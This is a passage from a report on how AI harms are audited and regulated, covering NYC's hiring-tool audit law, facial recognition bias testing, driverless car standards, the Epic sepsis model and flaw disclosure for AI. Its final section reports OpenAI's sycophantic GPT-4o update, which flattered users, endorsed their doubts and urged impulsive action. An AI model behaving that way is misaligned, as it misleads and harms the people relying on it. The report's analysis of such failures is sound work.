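These numbers don't prove widespread lawbreaking. An employer with no audit on its website might be breaking the law, but it might also use no such tool or have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that don't. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One employer in the study posted an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that the law didn't cover its tool.

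Most of the companies in the sample hire Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence about warehouses or restaurants. The law did change some employers' behavior. One told the researchers that it had stopped using the tools for jobs in New York, and Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found others that had avoided them even though nobody was enforcing the law. It isn't clear that applicants benefited, because the people who replaced the tools may also be biased and no law requires employers to publish audits of human reviewers.

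### Employers have reasons to hide bad results

Suppose an audit gives women an impact ratio of 0.6. If the employer posts the result, a rejected applicant's lawyer can use it as evidence of discrimination. If the employer posts nothing, it risks a civil penalty of up to $1,500 per violation, and penalties can accumulate daily. Wright and colleagues put the maximum at $547,500 a year and point out that a discrimination case could cost far more.

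Some employers seem to hide their results. In a companion study, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. People in the industry also said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, have a ratio below 0.8 for some group. Yet only nine of the 386 ratios in the audits that the Cornell students found were that low. This is what one would expect if employers withheld bad results, but it doesn't prove that they did, because employers with fairer tools may have been more willing to commission audits.

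If the EEOC withdraws its guidelines on selection rates, posting a low ratio may become less risky. Employers would then have less reason to hide a low ratio, but also less reason to raise it.

### The city rarely checked

DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises an audit by the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies. The comptroller examined New York City's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". When the comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, 75% never reached the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. The department had found one problem in its review of 32 companies' published audits, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations in the same audits.

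Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that one test caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. They work for a consultancy that sells Local Law 144 audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement, but the department's own account is almost as unfavorable. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), its then commissioner told the city council that the department had no expertise in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to make up for it.

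The department accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It refused to research why so few people complained, to look for violations without waiting for complaints, or to fully investigate the possible violations the comptroller had found. It also said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but it would have little evidence either way, because it waits for complaints and its hotline loses most of them.

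Enforcement may improve. According to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), the department now has more money and staff, a new research and analytics division, and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the FTC. The commissioner can also issue subpoenas, which investigators could use to find out how much weight an employer gives a tool's score. The Cornell students had no way to learn this.

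### What the impact ratio misses

The failures so far would have happened whatever number the law told auditors to calculate, but the impact ratio also has problems that would remain even if every employer obeyed the law. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) covers every audit the researchers could find up to November 2024, 116 audits in 44 reports. Two of the six researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns on discrimination, but the team published its data and code so that others can check the results.

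At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. This can be consistent with the Cornell study, where only nine of 386 ratios were that low, because those ratios came from 13 reports, or about 30 per report. If about 2% of ratios are low and they occur at random, roughly half of reports of that size will contain at least one.

Missing data was a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and the auditors had to leave those people out. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, an impact ratio of 0.9 for women. It also judges 50 people whose sex wasn't recorded. Gerchick and colleagues calculate the extremes of the ratio by assigning all the unknown applicants to one group. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, women's selection rate would be 45 ÷ 150, or 30%, and the ratio would be 0.6. If the tool selected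 all 50, the rate would be 95 ÷ 150, or 63%, and the ratio would be 1.27.

By this method, 70% of the ratios for which the researchers had enough information could have been below 0.8. That is a worst case, because the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When the researchers assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the rest, the share fell to 28%.

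Other weaknesses came from the choices that the city's rules allow:

- Invented data. An auditor may use "test data" if there aren't enough real applicants. About 16% of the reports did, and some auditors generated the applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores tend to make a tool look fair, whatever it does to real people.
- Pooled data. Several employers can share one audit of the same software. Each may set a different cut-off score, so the pooled result may not describe what any of them does.
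- Small groups. Auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In the Cornell study this removed 20% of the ratios, most of them for Indigenous groups.

The rule for tools that give scores can also miss bias. If 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, the impact ratio is a perfect 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and 16 of those are men, women's chance of an interview is a quarter of men's.

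Even the formula caused confusion. An impact ratio can't exceed 1 if the auditor divides each group's rate by the highest rate, yet 54% of the audits reported at least one ratio above 1. The law also leaves much of the method to the auditor. Cen and Alur point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) that New York's rules don't specify how auditors should get access to an algorithm or interpret what they find.

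Auditors could fix most of these problems with better data and clearer rules, but that would do nothing about the 373 employers in the Cornell study that posted no audit. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers file audits with the enforcing agency, which would publish them in one place. A city could also require every large employer to file either an audit or a signed statement that it uses no tool requiring one. Investigators could then check whether the statement was true.

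### Why rejected applicants rarely find out

New York's system relies heavily on complaints, but rejected applicants can rarely be confident that they have grounds for one. They see only their own result, and detecting bias requires comparing the results of many applicants, which only the employer or the software vendor has.

Many applicants don't know that an employer used software to assess them. The employer can give the required notice on its website, where few people will look. Even the Cornell students, who knew what to look for, clicked through an average of 17 pages per employer, often without finding a notice. Applicants who do see the notice still have little choice, because the employer doesn't have to offer them another way to apply.

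A lack of complaints is poor evidence that a tool is fair. American lenders must give people reasons when they refuse them credit, but those reasons may not reveal discrimination. A bank could truthfully tell a woman that it rejected her because of her employment record, and she would have no way to know that this reason excludes women more often than men. The bank may not know either, because lenders are generally barred from asking about race or sex for most loans other than mortgages.

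### Security failures are easier to see

Security audits can also certify paperwork rather than actual security, and Target had passed one shortly before its card breach. But in security, outsiders have better ways to find out that a certificate was wrong than they do in AI.

In penetration testing, a company hires people to try to break into its systems. If they get in, the company has a weakness, even if its documents show none. Real attacks also produce evidence that doesn't depend on the auditor. Stolen card numbers turn up for sale, ransomware locks people out of their files, and notification laws require companies to tell the victims.

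A biased hiring tool doesn't cause any such event. It produces a list of candidates, the employer hires someone competent from it, and nobody notices who was left off. Researchers can send an employer pairs of fictitious applications that differ only in the applicant's name, which is probably the nearest thing to a penetration test. This test would detect a tool that reacts to names, but not one that, like the mortgage model, penalises part-time work.

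Outcome data can also reveal bias. American mortgage lenders have to report the race and sex of their applicants and the outcome of each application, and the government publishes much of this. A journalist could find the bank's gap without seeing its model or its ISO certificate. Bias is harder to notice because there is no attacker, but a law that requires companies to disclose outcomes can partly make up for that.

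### Legal protection for following a framework

Some states have offered companies a legal defence if they follow a recognised framework, much as Ohio does for cybersecurity. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 would have required companies to take "reasonable care" to prevent discrimination by AI systems used for important decisions. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) explains that companies using such systems could have shown this care with a risk-management programme consistent with the NIST framework. A company like the bank might have used its documented decision to launch a biased model as part of its defence.

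Nobody will ever use that defence, because Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement law on 14 May 2026, weeks before the original was due to take effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026). According to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*, the new law drops the duty of care, the required risk-management programme and the defences, and leaves discrimination to existing law. Companies will instead have to tell people when software materially influences an important decision about them. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026) adds that people who get an unfavourable decision will have the right to receive an explanation, correct their data and obtain meaningful human review.

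The new law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it. The law should help rejected people learn that software was involved, but they will still find it hard to tell whether the software treats their group worse, because each explanation covers only one person.

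Texas still has a defence of this kind, in a law that took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Baker Botts lists several ways for a company to avoid liability, including substantially complying with the NIST framework or another recognised standard, and discovering the violation through its own testing. The law bans only intentional discrimination, so it probably would not cover the accidental bias in the mortgage model anyway. It also overrides local rules on the use of AI (Texas Legislature, 2025), so a Texan city could not require audits as New York does.

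The NIST framework has no pass mark, so substantial compliance with it is hard to define. A judge could check that a company had a policy, a list of risks and some test results, but the bank had all of these. The argument for protecting companies that test their own systems is better. New York's employers had reason to hide bad audits because posting them invited lawsuits. A state could offer some protection to employers that publish their results and fix the problems they find, which would reward them for something an outsider can check.

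### Proposals for an audit standards board

Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* that writing more standards for AI audits could do harm, because the standards multiply, conflict and soon go out of date. For example, ChatGPT gained a new underlying model and the ability to handle images in less than a year, so a standard written for its first version would soon have missed much of what it could do. They want a permanent board that would keep revising audit methods, as accounting boards do for company accounts.

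The paper makes several recommendations for the audits themselves:

- Auditors should examine how a company develops a system as well as the finished product, because poisoned training data may leave no visible trace in the model.
- They should report serious problems even if the company has since fixed them. Otherwise the company can use the auditor as a free tester, and the public never learns how unsafe the first version was.
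- Auditors may sign confidentiality agreements, but the agreements should be public so that people know what an auditor can't reveal.

Manheim and colleagues also warn that companies treat a numerical limit as a target. If a rule permits a certain amount of bias and reducing bias costs money, a company has a reason to stop just inside the limit. A board could respond by changing its tests, but companies need some notice of what a test will require. Changing the limits every few months would make compliance harder to plan and prove.

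The paper distinguishes auditing from deciding what is acceptable. For example, a financial audit that reveals a company owes more than it owns has done its job. Local Law 144 likewise requires employers to disclose their ratios and leaves other laws to deal with bad ones. But hardly anyone insisted on seeing New York's bias audits the way investors and regulators insist on seeing a company's accounts.

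The proposal is based on comparisons with other industries, and nobody has tested such a board on AI. Someone would also have to decide who sits on the board, which has been a persistent problem for the EU's standards committee. Manheim and colleagues want AI companies to take an active part, partly because companies are more likely to accept rules they helped to write, but they also warn that industry can capture the bodies that regulate it.

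A board could have improved the audits that New York employers published by banning random scores, settling which group to divide by and telling auditors how to handle missing data. But it would have needed help from lawmakers to stop employers from deciding for themselves whether they needed an audit.

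## Standards for AI harms that have no attacker

New York left each employer to arrange its own bias audit. Facial recognition software gets a much better check, because a government laboratory runs it on photographs its developers have never seen. Driverless cars and medical software have their own tests and standards. All three technologies can hurt people without an attacker. If standards don't work for such harms, as is commonly claimed, they should fail in all three fields.

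### How NIST measures false matches

Facial recognition software compares two photographs and scores how similar the faces are. The system's owner chooses a threshold, and any pair that scores above it counts as a match. The software can fail to match two photos of the same person, or falsely match photos of two different people. A traveller whom a passport gate fails to recognise can usually try again. A false match can let an impostor through the gate or make an innocent person a suspect.

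Any developer can send NIST an algorithm and have it tested free of charge. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains how the agency looks for differences between groups:

1. It sorts portraits by the person's age, sex and region of birth, which gives 50 groups.
2. It sets each algorithm's threshold so that the overall false match rate is 3 in 100,000.
3. It compares portraits of different people from the same group and counts the false matches.
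4. It publishes the highest and lowest group rates for each algorithm, and the ratio between them.

NIST uses one threshold for everyone because real passport gates normally do too. If an algorithm gives pairs of West African faces higher similarity scores than pairs of East European faces, more of the West African pairs will score above the threshold.

In December 2019, NIST published results for 189 face recognition algorithms from 99 developers, based on 18.27 million images from government databases. When comparing pairs of photos, many algorithms falsely matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces. Some algorithms from Asian developers had no such gap between Asian and white faces, which suggests that training data was part of the cause, although NIST didn't investigate this. In searches of a police database, African American women had higher rates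 of false matches, but the fairest algorithms were also among the most accurate.

Fairness is easier to test in face recognition than in COMPAS, where reasonable measures of fairness conflict. This is because two photographs either show the same person or they don't, and a false match is clearly a bad result.

In *Face Recognition*, Grother (2026), a NIST scientist who led the 2019 study, reports that false match rates still vary between groups for most of the algorithms that developers submit. Among men aged 20 to 35, one algorithm falsely matched pairs of men from Poland about once in 24,000 comparisons and pairs from Ghana about once in 1,550.

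Overall accuracy has improved greatly. According to Grother, a leading algorithm will now always find a person who is in the database if the photos are reasonably clear and weren't taken too many years apart. NIST's tests probably encouraged this, because companies advertise their rankings. The French company Idemia, for example, announced in August 2026 that it had come first in searches of mugshots (ID Tech's *IDEMIA reports top placements in latest NIST face recognition tests* (2026)). But machine learning improved in most fields over the same years, so it is hard to say how much the tests contributed.

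The international standard ISO/IEC 19795-10 sets requirements for estimating and reporting how a biometric system's performance varies between demographic groups (ISO, 2024). It applies to systems in use as well as to algorithms in a laboratory, and testers need to know the demographic make-up of the population they are interested in (BSI's *Information technology biometric performance testing and reporting*). Neither the standard nor NIST certifies algorithms or sets a maximum ratio between groups.

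The vote to approve the standard was unanimous (Biometric Update's *International standard for biometric bias measurement unanimously approved*). Agreement was probably easier because the standard specifies how to measure a difference but not how large a difference is acceptable.

### The owner's choice of threshold

NIST's results can't tell a buyer how many mistakes a system will make in use, because that also depends on how many faces it searches. Grother imagines a casino with a list of 500 known cheats and software with a false match rate of one in a million. The software compares each visitor with 500 faces, so the chance of a false match is about 500 in a million, or one in 2,000. With 10,000 visitors a day, the casino would get about five false alarms. If it expanded the list to 50,000 faces and changed nothing else, it would get nearly 500. (Some algorithms adjust for the size of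 the list, and for them the number would grow much less.)

British police run around 25,000 facial recognition searches a month against about 19 million custody photographs, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The Home Office commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, to test the software. At a low threshold, the software produced false matches in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people, according to figures reproduced by the AI Incident Database. These gaps are as large as the worst that NIST found in 2019.

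Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and greatly reduced it by raising the threshold. But the share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56% to 14%, forces complained about losing leads, and the chiefs reversed the decision the following month (Wilding and Boffey, *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*). Some of the lost leads were presumably correct, but the police weighed that loss largely in private. Britain's data protection regulator said it did not learn of the bias until more than a year later (ICO, *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report*, 2025).

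The Home Office chose a new algorithm from Idemia partly for its performance in tests, and the laboratory found settings at which the algorithm's accuracy didn't vary significantly between groups. Upgrading the existing software might have reduced the bias sooner. The police were using version 5.5 of Cognitec's software when version 5.9 was available, and Cognitec says the later versions have much less bias (Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*).

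Police can still choose different settings for the new algorithm. The Home Office says it will monitor the results, but treats any later change to the settings as a matter of operational policy for the police.

### Wrongful arrests

Police often configure their software to return a fixed number of candidates, however low the scores. If the suspect isn't in the database, every candidate is wrong. Officers are supposed to reject the wrong ones, but Grother warns that people find it hard to compare unfamiliar faces. The software makes this even harder by selecting, from millions of photos, the people who look most like the suspect.

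In August 2024, Florida police arrested Robert Dillon on suspicion of trying to lure a child at a McDonald's more than 300 miles from his home. The ACLU of Florida's *Florida man sues police over wrongful arrest* gives Dillon's side, since the group's lawyers represent him. A sheriff's office employee ran grainy surveillance photos through facial recognition software, which suggested Dillon as a match. A restaurant worker then picked his photo out of a line-up. The identification added little evidence, because the software had already selected Dillon for his resemblance to the suspect.

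According to the ACLU, police didn't tell the court that another worker had called the suspect a regular customer, or that licence-plate cameras hadn't recorded Dillon's car nearby. Prosecutors later dropped the charges. The ACLU counts 15 known wrongful arrests of this kind in the United States. There may be others in which the defendant never learned that police had used the software.

The software, which ran on Idemia's algorithms, gave Dillon a similarity score of 93% (Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*). That score measures how alike the two photos looked, not the probability that Dillon was the culprit. Idemia's ranking in NIST's tests doesn't show that the Florida system was equally good, because the police may have had an older version. Even the best algorithm would sometimes return an innocent lookalike, and police who treat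 a match as proof will then arrest the wrong person.

Many police departments already have a rule against arresting someone on a facial recognition match alone. In Florence, Kentucky, police policy treats a match only as a lead, according to a lawsuit by Alain Vizcay Osorio. A detective there allegedly relied on a match alone to arrest Osorio for cheque fraud. In Reno, an officer testified that such an arrest required corroboration and that there had been none (Biometric Update, *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*). A Tennessee woman who spent six months in jail is suing over similar conduct by police in North Dakota (McConvey, 2026, *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*).

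The requirement that police find other evidence before arresting anyone is clear, and an outsider can check whether a detective met it. But nobody with the power to stop Osorio's arrest checked in time. In November 2026 a federal judge let his case proceed and ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on an AI match (ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026)). The judge also thought the detective would probably have been refused a warrant if he had fully explained how he identified Osorio.

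### Two standards for driverless cars

Car engineers have a standard for harm that involves neither an attacker nor a broken part. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers cars that work as designed but are dangerous because the design can't cope with a situation. For example, a car whose components all work might still brake hard on a motorway because its radar mistakes a metal bridge for an obstacle. Separate standards cover faulty components (ISO 26262) and cyber-attacks (ISO/SAE 21434).

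Under ISO 21448, a manufacturer specifies what the car should do and where it will drive. Its engineers look for conditions that could expose a weakness, such as low sun or a bridge just beyond a dip in the road, and estimate the harm that could follow. They then improve the design or restrict where the car can go, and test it again. Engineers can test known hazards one by one, but finding unknown ones takes a great deal of varied driving, on real roads and in simulation.

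UL 4600, first published in 2020 by the American safety organisation UL, requires a safety case of the kind that OpenAI hopes to write for its models. A company that claims its cars can avoid pedestrians at night must divide this into smaller claims, such as that the sensors detect people in dark clothing and that the car can brake in time, and support each with evidence. The standard lists many hazards and common mistakes, which help an independent assessor find gaps. The company must also keep measuring safety after release to check whether any part of its argument was wrong.

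Neither standard sets a maximum crash rate. Like the EU's draft on managing AI risks, ISO 21448 leaves the manufacturer to choose and justify its own limit. Manufacturers of driverless cars at least have an obvious comparison in human drivers, since most people would agree that the cars should injure fewer people.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, has published crash figures for 220 million miles driven without a human driver through March 2026. The percentages below come from CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026), and the numbers of crashes avoided come from EVWire's *Waymo safety update*. Together they give a rough count of Waymo's crashes.

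| Type of crash | Reduction compared with human drivers | Crashes avoided | Waymo's crashes (implied) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 94% | 45 | About 3 |
| Airbag deployed | 82% | 306 | About 67 |
| Any reported injury | 82% | 707 | About 155 |

The figures include crashes that were someone else's fault. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues), an earlier study of 56.7 million miles, describes the method. It used police crash reports and state mileage data to estimate how often human drivers would have crashed over the same distance in the same areas. Waymo had 92% fewer crashes with pedestrians and 96% fewer at intersections (eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*).

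Waymo's own researchers made this comparison, and the result depends on their estimate for human drivers. People often don't report minor crashes to the police, so the comparison is most reliable for serious ones. There were few serious crashes, but if human drivers really would have had about 48, Waymo is very unlikely to have had only three by luck. The figures are much weaker evidence about deaths alone. Americans have a little more than one road death per 100 million miles, so human drivers would probably have had only two or three over this distance.

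The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, also found that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers. But its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* notes that companies have to report only their crashes, not their mileage. Waymo discloses its mileage voluntarily and other companies don't, so outsiders can't calculate those companies' crash rates.

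Waymo's record shows that a driverless car can be safer than a human driver, but it doesn't show that ISO 21448 or UL 4600 made it safer. American federal law requires neither standard. Waymo also spent years testing its cars, fitted them with expensive sensors and limited where they could drive. Without other companies' mileage, researchers can't tell how much the standards contributed.

### The Cruise accident

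Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, reported in 2023 that its cars had 54% fewer collisions than human drivers over their first million driverless miles. That distance is far too short to measure the risk of serious injury.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car started to pull over with the woman trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

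ISO 21448 addresses this sort of hazard. Pulling over is usually sensible after a minor collision, but the design didn't allow for a person under the car. A manufacturer could follow the standard conscientiously and still not think of that situation until it happened.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. Officials said the company hadn't told them about the dragging, which Cruise disputed. In 2024 Cruise admitted giving federal investigators a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis that same year. The state could take the cars off the road without first settling whether Cruise had followed a standard, though demanding a better document wouldn't have prevented the accident.

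### Medical software that changes after approval

Medical regulators traditionally approved a fixed product, and a manufacturer that changed it significantly had to apply again. That doesn't suit software that its developer retrains every few months. In 2022 Congress allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve some changes in advance, through a "predetermined change control plan". The FDA's guidance expects a plan to have three parts:

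- A description of the changes the manufacturer intends to make.
- A protocol for making and testing them, including the results the new version must achieve.
- An assessment of the benefits and risks.

For example, the plan for a tool that detects strokes on brain scans might let the manufacturer retrain the tool for a new brand of scanner, provided that it still finds at least 95% of the strokes in a specified set of scans. If the retrained version finds only 93%, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. The manufacturer has to apply again if it wants the tool to look for tumours as well.

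Under a similar rule in the EU's AI Act, a provider doesn't need a new conformity assessment for changes it planned and documented at the first one. IEC 62304, an international standard for medical software, also requires manufacturers to analyse the effects of each change and retest what it affects. These rules turn a vague duty to keep software safe into requirements that an outsider can check. However, a tool can perform worse even if its code doesn't change, because a hospital's patients or equipment may differ from those in the manufacturer's tests.

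### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and prompt antibiotics can save the patient. Epic, which makes medical-records software for many American hospitals, built a model to warn staff which patients were likely to develop sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model, which the FDA had not reviewed.

Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a patient who develops sepsis a higher score than one who doesn't, so random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect model would get 1. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, an independent test published in 2021 by Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues, examined 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63.

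Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays. At an alert threshold within the range Epic recommended, the model missed 1,709 of them, or 67%. It would have flagged 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis. It identified just 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated promptly.

Epic replied that hospitals needed to tune the model before using it. But one of the model's inputs was whether a doctor had ordered antibiotics. A doctor who orders antibiotics may already suspect sepsis, in which case an alert comes too late to be much use. In 2022, the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model to rely less on such orders and now advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data.

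Later studies of the original model had mixed results. In 2024 Fahad Kamran, Jenna Wiens and colleagues, also at Michigan, found that its scores from before doctors suspected sepsis were about as accurate as chance. But in a randomised trial of 598 emergency patients in Cleveland, which Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues published in 2022, patients whose doctors and pharmacists saw the model's alerts got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the rest. An alert can apparently help even if the model mostly flags patients whom staff already suspect of having sepsis, perhaps because it prompts busy staff to act.

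A hospital could have found most of these problems by running the model on its own patients for a few months without showing anyone the alerts. A rule requiring this would be easy to state and check. Nobody required hospitals to do it, though, and many lack the staff.

### Why a chatbot is harder to test

The tests and standards in these fields were most useful when the software had a narrow task, people agreed on what counted as harm, the tests resembled real use, and a regulator or buyer acted on the results. The British police software and Epic's model both met the first two conditions, but the police overrode the test results for a time, and hospitals adopted Epic's model before independent researchers had tested it on realistic cases.

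| | Facial recognition | Driverless taxi | Sepsis model | General-purpose chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow task | Yes | Yes, in a limited area | Yes | No |
| Agreed harm | False match | Injury | Missed case or false alarm | Only for some answers |
| Realistic tests | Partly | Yes, on public roads | Only after adoption | Seldom |
| Someone who acts on results | Some buyers | State regulators | Epic, after criticism | Some business customers |

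People may ask a general-purpose chatbot about subjects as different as tax returns, poems and chest pain. A car company can restrict its driverless taxis to certain streets and weather, but a chatbot's developer can't list everything people will ask, so it is hard to say what a representative test would contain.

Almost everyone agrees that a chatbot should not encourage suicide, and testers can measure how often it does so in a set of conversations. People disagree much more about whether a chatbot's answer to a question about immigration is biased, and testers have no correct answer to check against, as they do when a face recognition system compares two photographs of the same person.

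Tests with short questions and known answers imitate real use poorly. A patient may leave out an important symptom, mention it an hour later, or ignore good advice. Developers usually don't know what a person did after closing the chat, so the resulting harms are harder to count than crashes or false matches.

Most users also lack the Home Office's power as a buyer. The Home Office could compare suppliers' algorithms on millions of photos and reject the worse ones. Someone who uses a free chatbot can't run such a test, and the developer would barely notice if they left.

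An organisation can set much of the missing standard itself by giving the chatbot one job. Suppose a hospital wants to use it only to draft discharge letters. Doctors can agree that a wrong dose is a harm, count the wrong doses in 500 drafts, and compare the error rate with that of letters doctors wrote. The hospital can refuse to buy the software if it does worse. It would have to repeat the test whenever the developer updated the model, and it would learn very little from the results about the medical advice that the same model gives to patients at home.

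## Finding and repairing faults after release

A hospital that retests its chatbot after every update will still miss some faults, because doctors will use it in ways the testers didn't think of. Security specialists try to prevent vulnerabilities, but they expect to miss some and prepare to find and fix those later. In *Towards a Responsible AI Development Lifecycle*, Galinkin (2022) urged people working on AI ethics to do the same.

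### How engineers fixed Log4j

A great many programs use Log4j, a free component that keeps a record of events such as logins. In 2021 an engineer discovered that an attacker could type a short line of text into a login form and, if Log4j recorded it, make the computer download and run the attacker's code. The response went through the usual five steps:

1. Private report. On 24 November the engineer, who worked for the Chinese company Alibaba, told the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains Log4j. This gave Apache time to work on a fix before attackers heard of the problem.
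2. Public identifier. The vulnerability became CVE-2021-44228 in the shared naming scheme.
3. Severity score. It scored 10 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), partly because an attacker needed no password. Companies use these scores to decide what to fix first.
4. Patch. Details became public on 9 December, and by the next day Apache had released a corrected version. The correction turned out to be incomplete, so Apache released another within days, and the remaining weakness got its own CVE number.
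5. Confirmation. Companies searched their computers for the affected versions. The US cybersecurity agency CISA gave federal agencies until 23 December to deal with the most exposed systems and made them report back.

The last step was the hardest, because many companies didn't know that products they had bought contained Log4j. A US government review board expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer.

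### The same steps for a biased chatbot

Suppose a chatbot advises women to ask for lower salaries than men with the same experience. A user who notices this can report it, but one low figure proves little, unlike the single working example that was all the Alibaba engineer needed. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) points out that everyone expects machine learning to make some mistakes, so a report has to show a pattern in a fair sample. The user could send the chatbot pairs of questions that differ only in the person's sex. If the chatbot gives the woman the lower figure in 55% of pairs, instead of the 50% expected by chance, the user would need nearly 800 pairs to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference.

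The chatbot's bias wouldn't qualify for a CVE number either. The CVE programme defines a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit to damage a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, and the biased advice damages none of them. Even if the bias had a CVE number, users might not know whether their version was affected, because developers often change a chatbot without showing users a version number.

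CVSS would be little help in judging how serious the bias is, because its scores depend on how an attacker could get in and what damage they could do to the system. A woman who asks for $2,000 too little may never notice, but the total loss could be huge if a million women follow the same advice. Academics consulted for *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) raised this problem about flattery and subtle misinformation, which can look minor for each user and be severe across a society. In response, *FLARE-AI* asks for separate ratings of the harm to individuals and to society.

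The process breaks down most at the patch. Apache's engineers could find the faulty code and change it, but the chatbot's bias has no single location because it comes from the combined effect of a vast number of weights. The developer can retrain the model on better answers about salaries, but the bias may return when a woman asks what to charge as a freelancer. Retraining can also change behaviour that was fine before. In 2024 Google's Gemini produced pictures of racially diverse Nazis, and Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) suggest in *From Incidents to Insights* that Google may have overcorrected an earlier bias. A fault can also reappear in a later version of the model, so Cattell and colleagues want developers to keep the examples from each accepted report and test every new version on them.

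A repair can be easier to confirm for a chatbot than it was for Log4j. If the developer runs the model on its own computers, everyone gets the new version at once, and outsiders can repeat the 800 comparisons to see whether the bias is gone. But if the developer has withdrawn the old version, outsiders can no longer show that it was biased.

### OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o

In April 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

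OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks that the update had gone through:

- Automated tests measured its ability in mathematics, coding and conversation, as well as its personality. The results generally looked good.
- Safety tests, which could block a launch, mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. They also covered questions about subjects such as suicide and health.
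- Expert testers spent time talking to the model. Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy.
- A small number of users tried the update, and they seemed to like it.

OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged sycophancy, but none of the launch tests measured it. The company relied on the good numbers despite the testers' unease, a decision it later called wrong.

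User feedback was also part of the cause. OpenAI had begun to train the model partly on whether people rated its answers thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. The company thinks this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the training signal that had kept sycophancy in check. An engineer looking for the cause would therefore have found no fault in any single change.

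OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and the company's monitoring had made the problem clear. Late that night, staff reduced the worst effects by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days, whereas some companies took years to replace Log4j.

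Willison (2025), a software developer who had criticised the first statement as thin, compared the second to a good report on a computer outage, except that the fault was in the model's personality. But OpenAI wrote both statements, and outsiders can't check how early its staff had warning signs.

The speed also depended on having a good version to go back to. One update had made the sycophancy much worse, so OpenAI could remove that update while it worked on a proper fix. If every version of a chatbot has given women lower salary figures, there is no earlier version to restore, and the developer has to retrain the model and hope that nothing else changes. The rollback also did not help anyone who had already acted on the model's advice.

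OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch, even if those concerns rest on testers' judgement. The tests are much easier for an outsider to check than the promise. An auditor can ask to see the tests and their results, but can't easily tell whether managers took a tester's concerns seriously enough.

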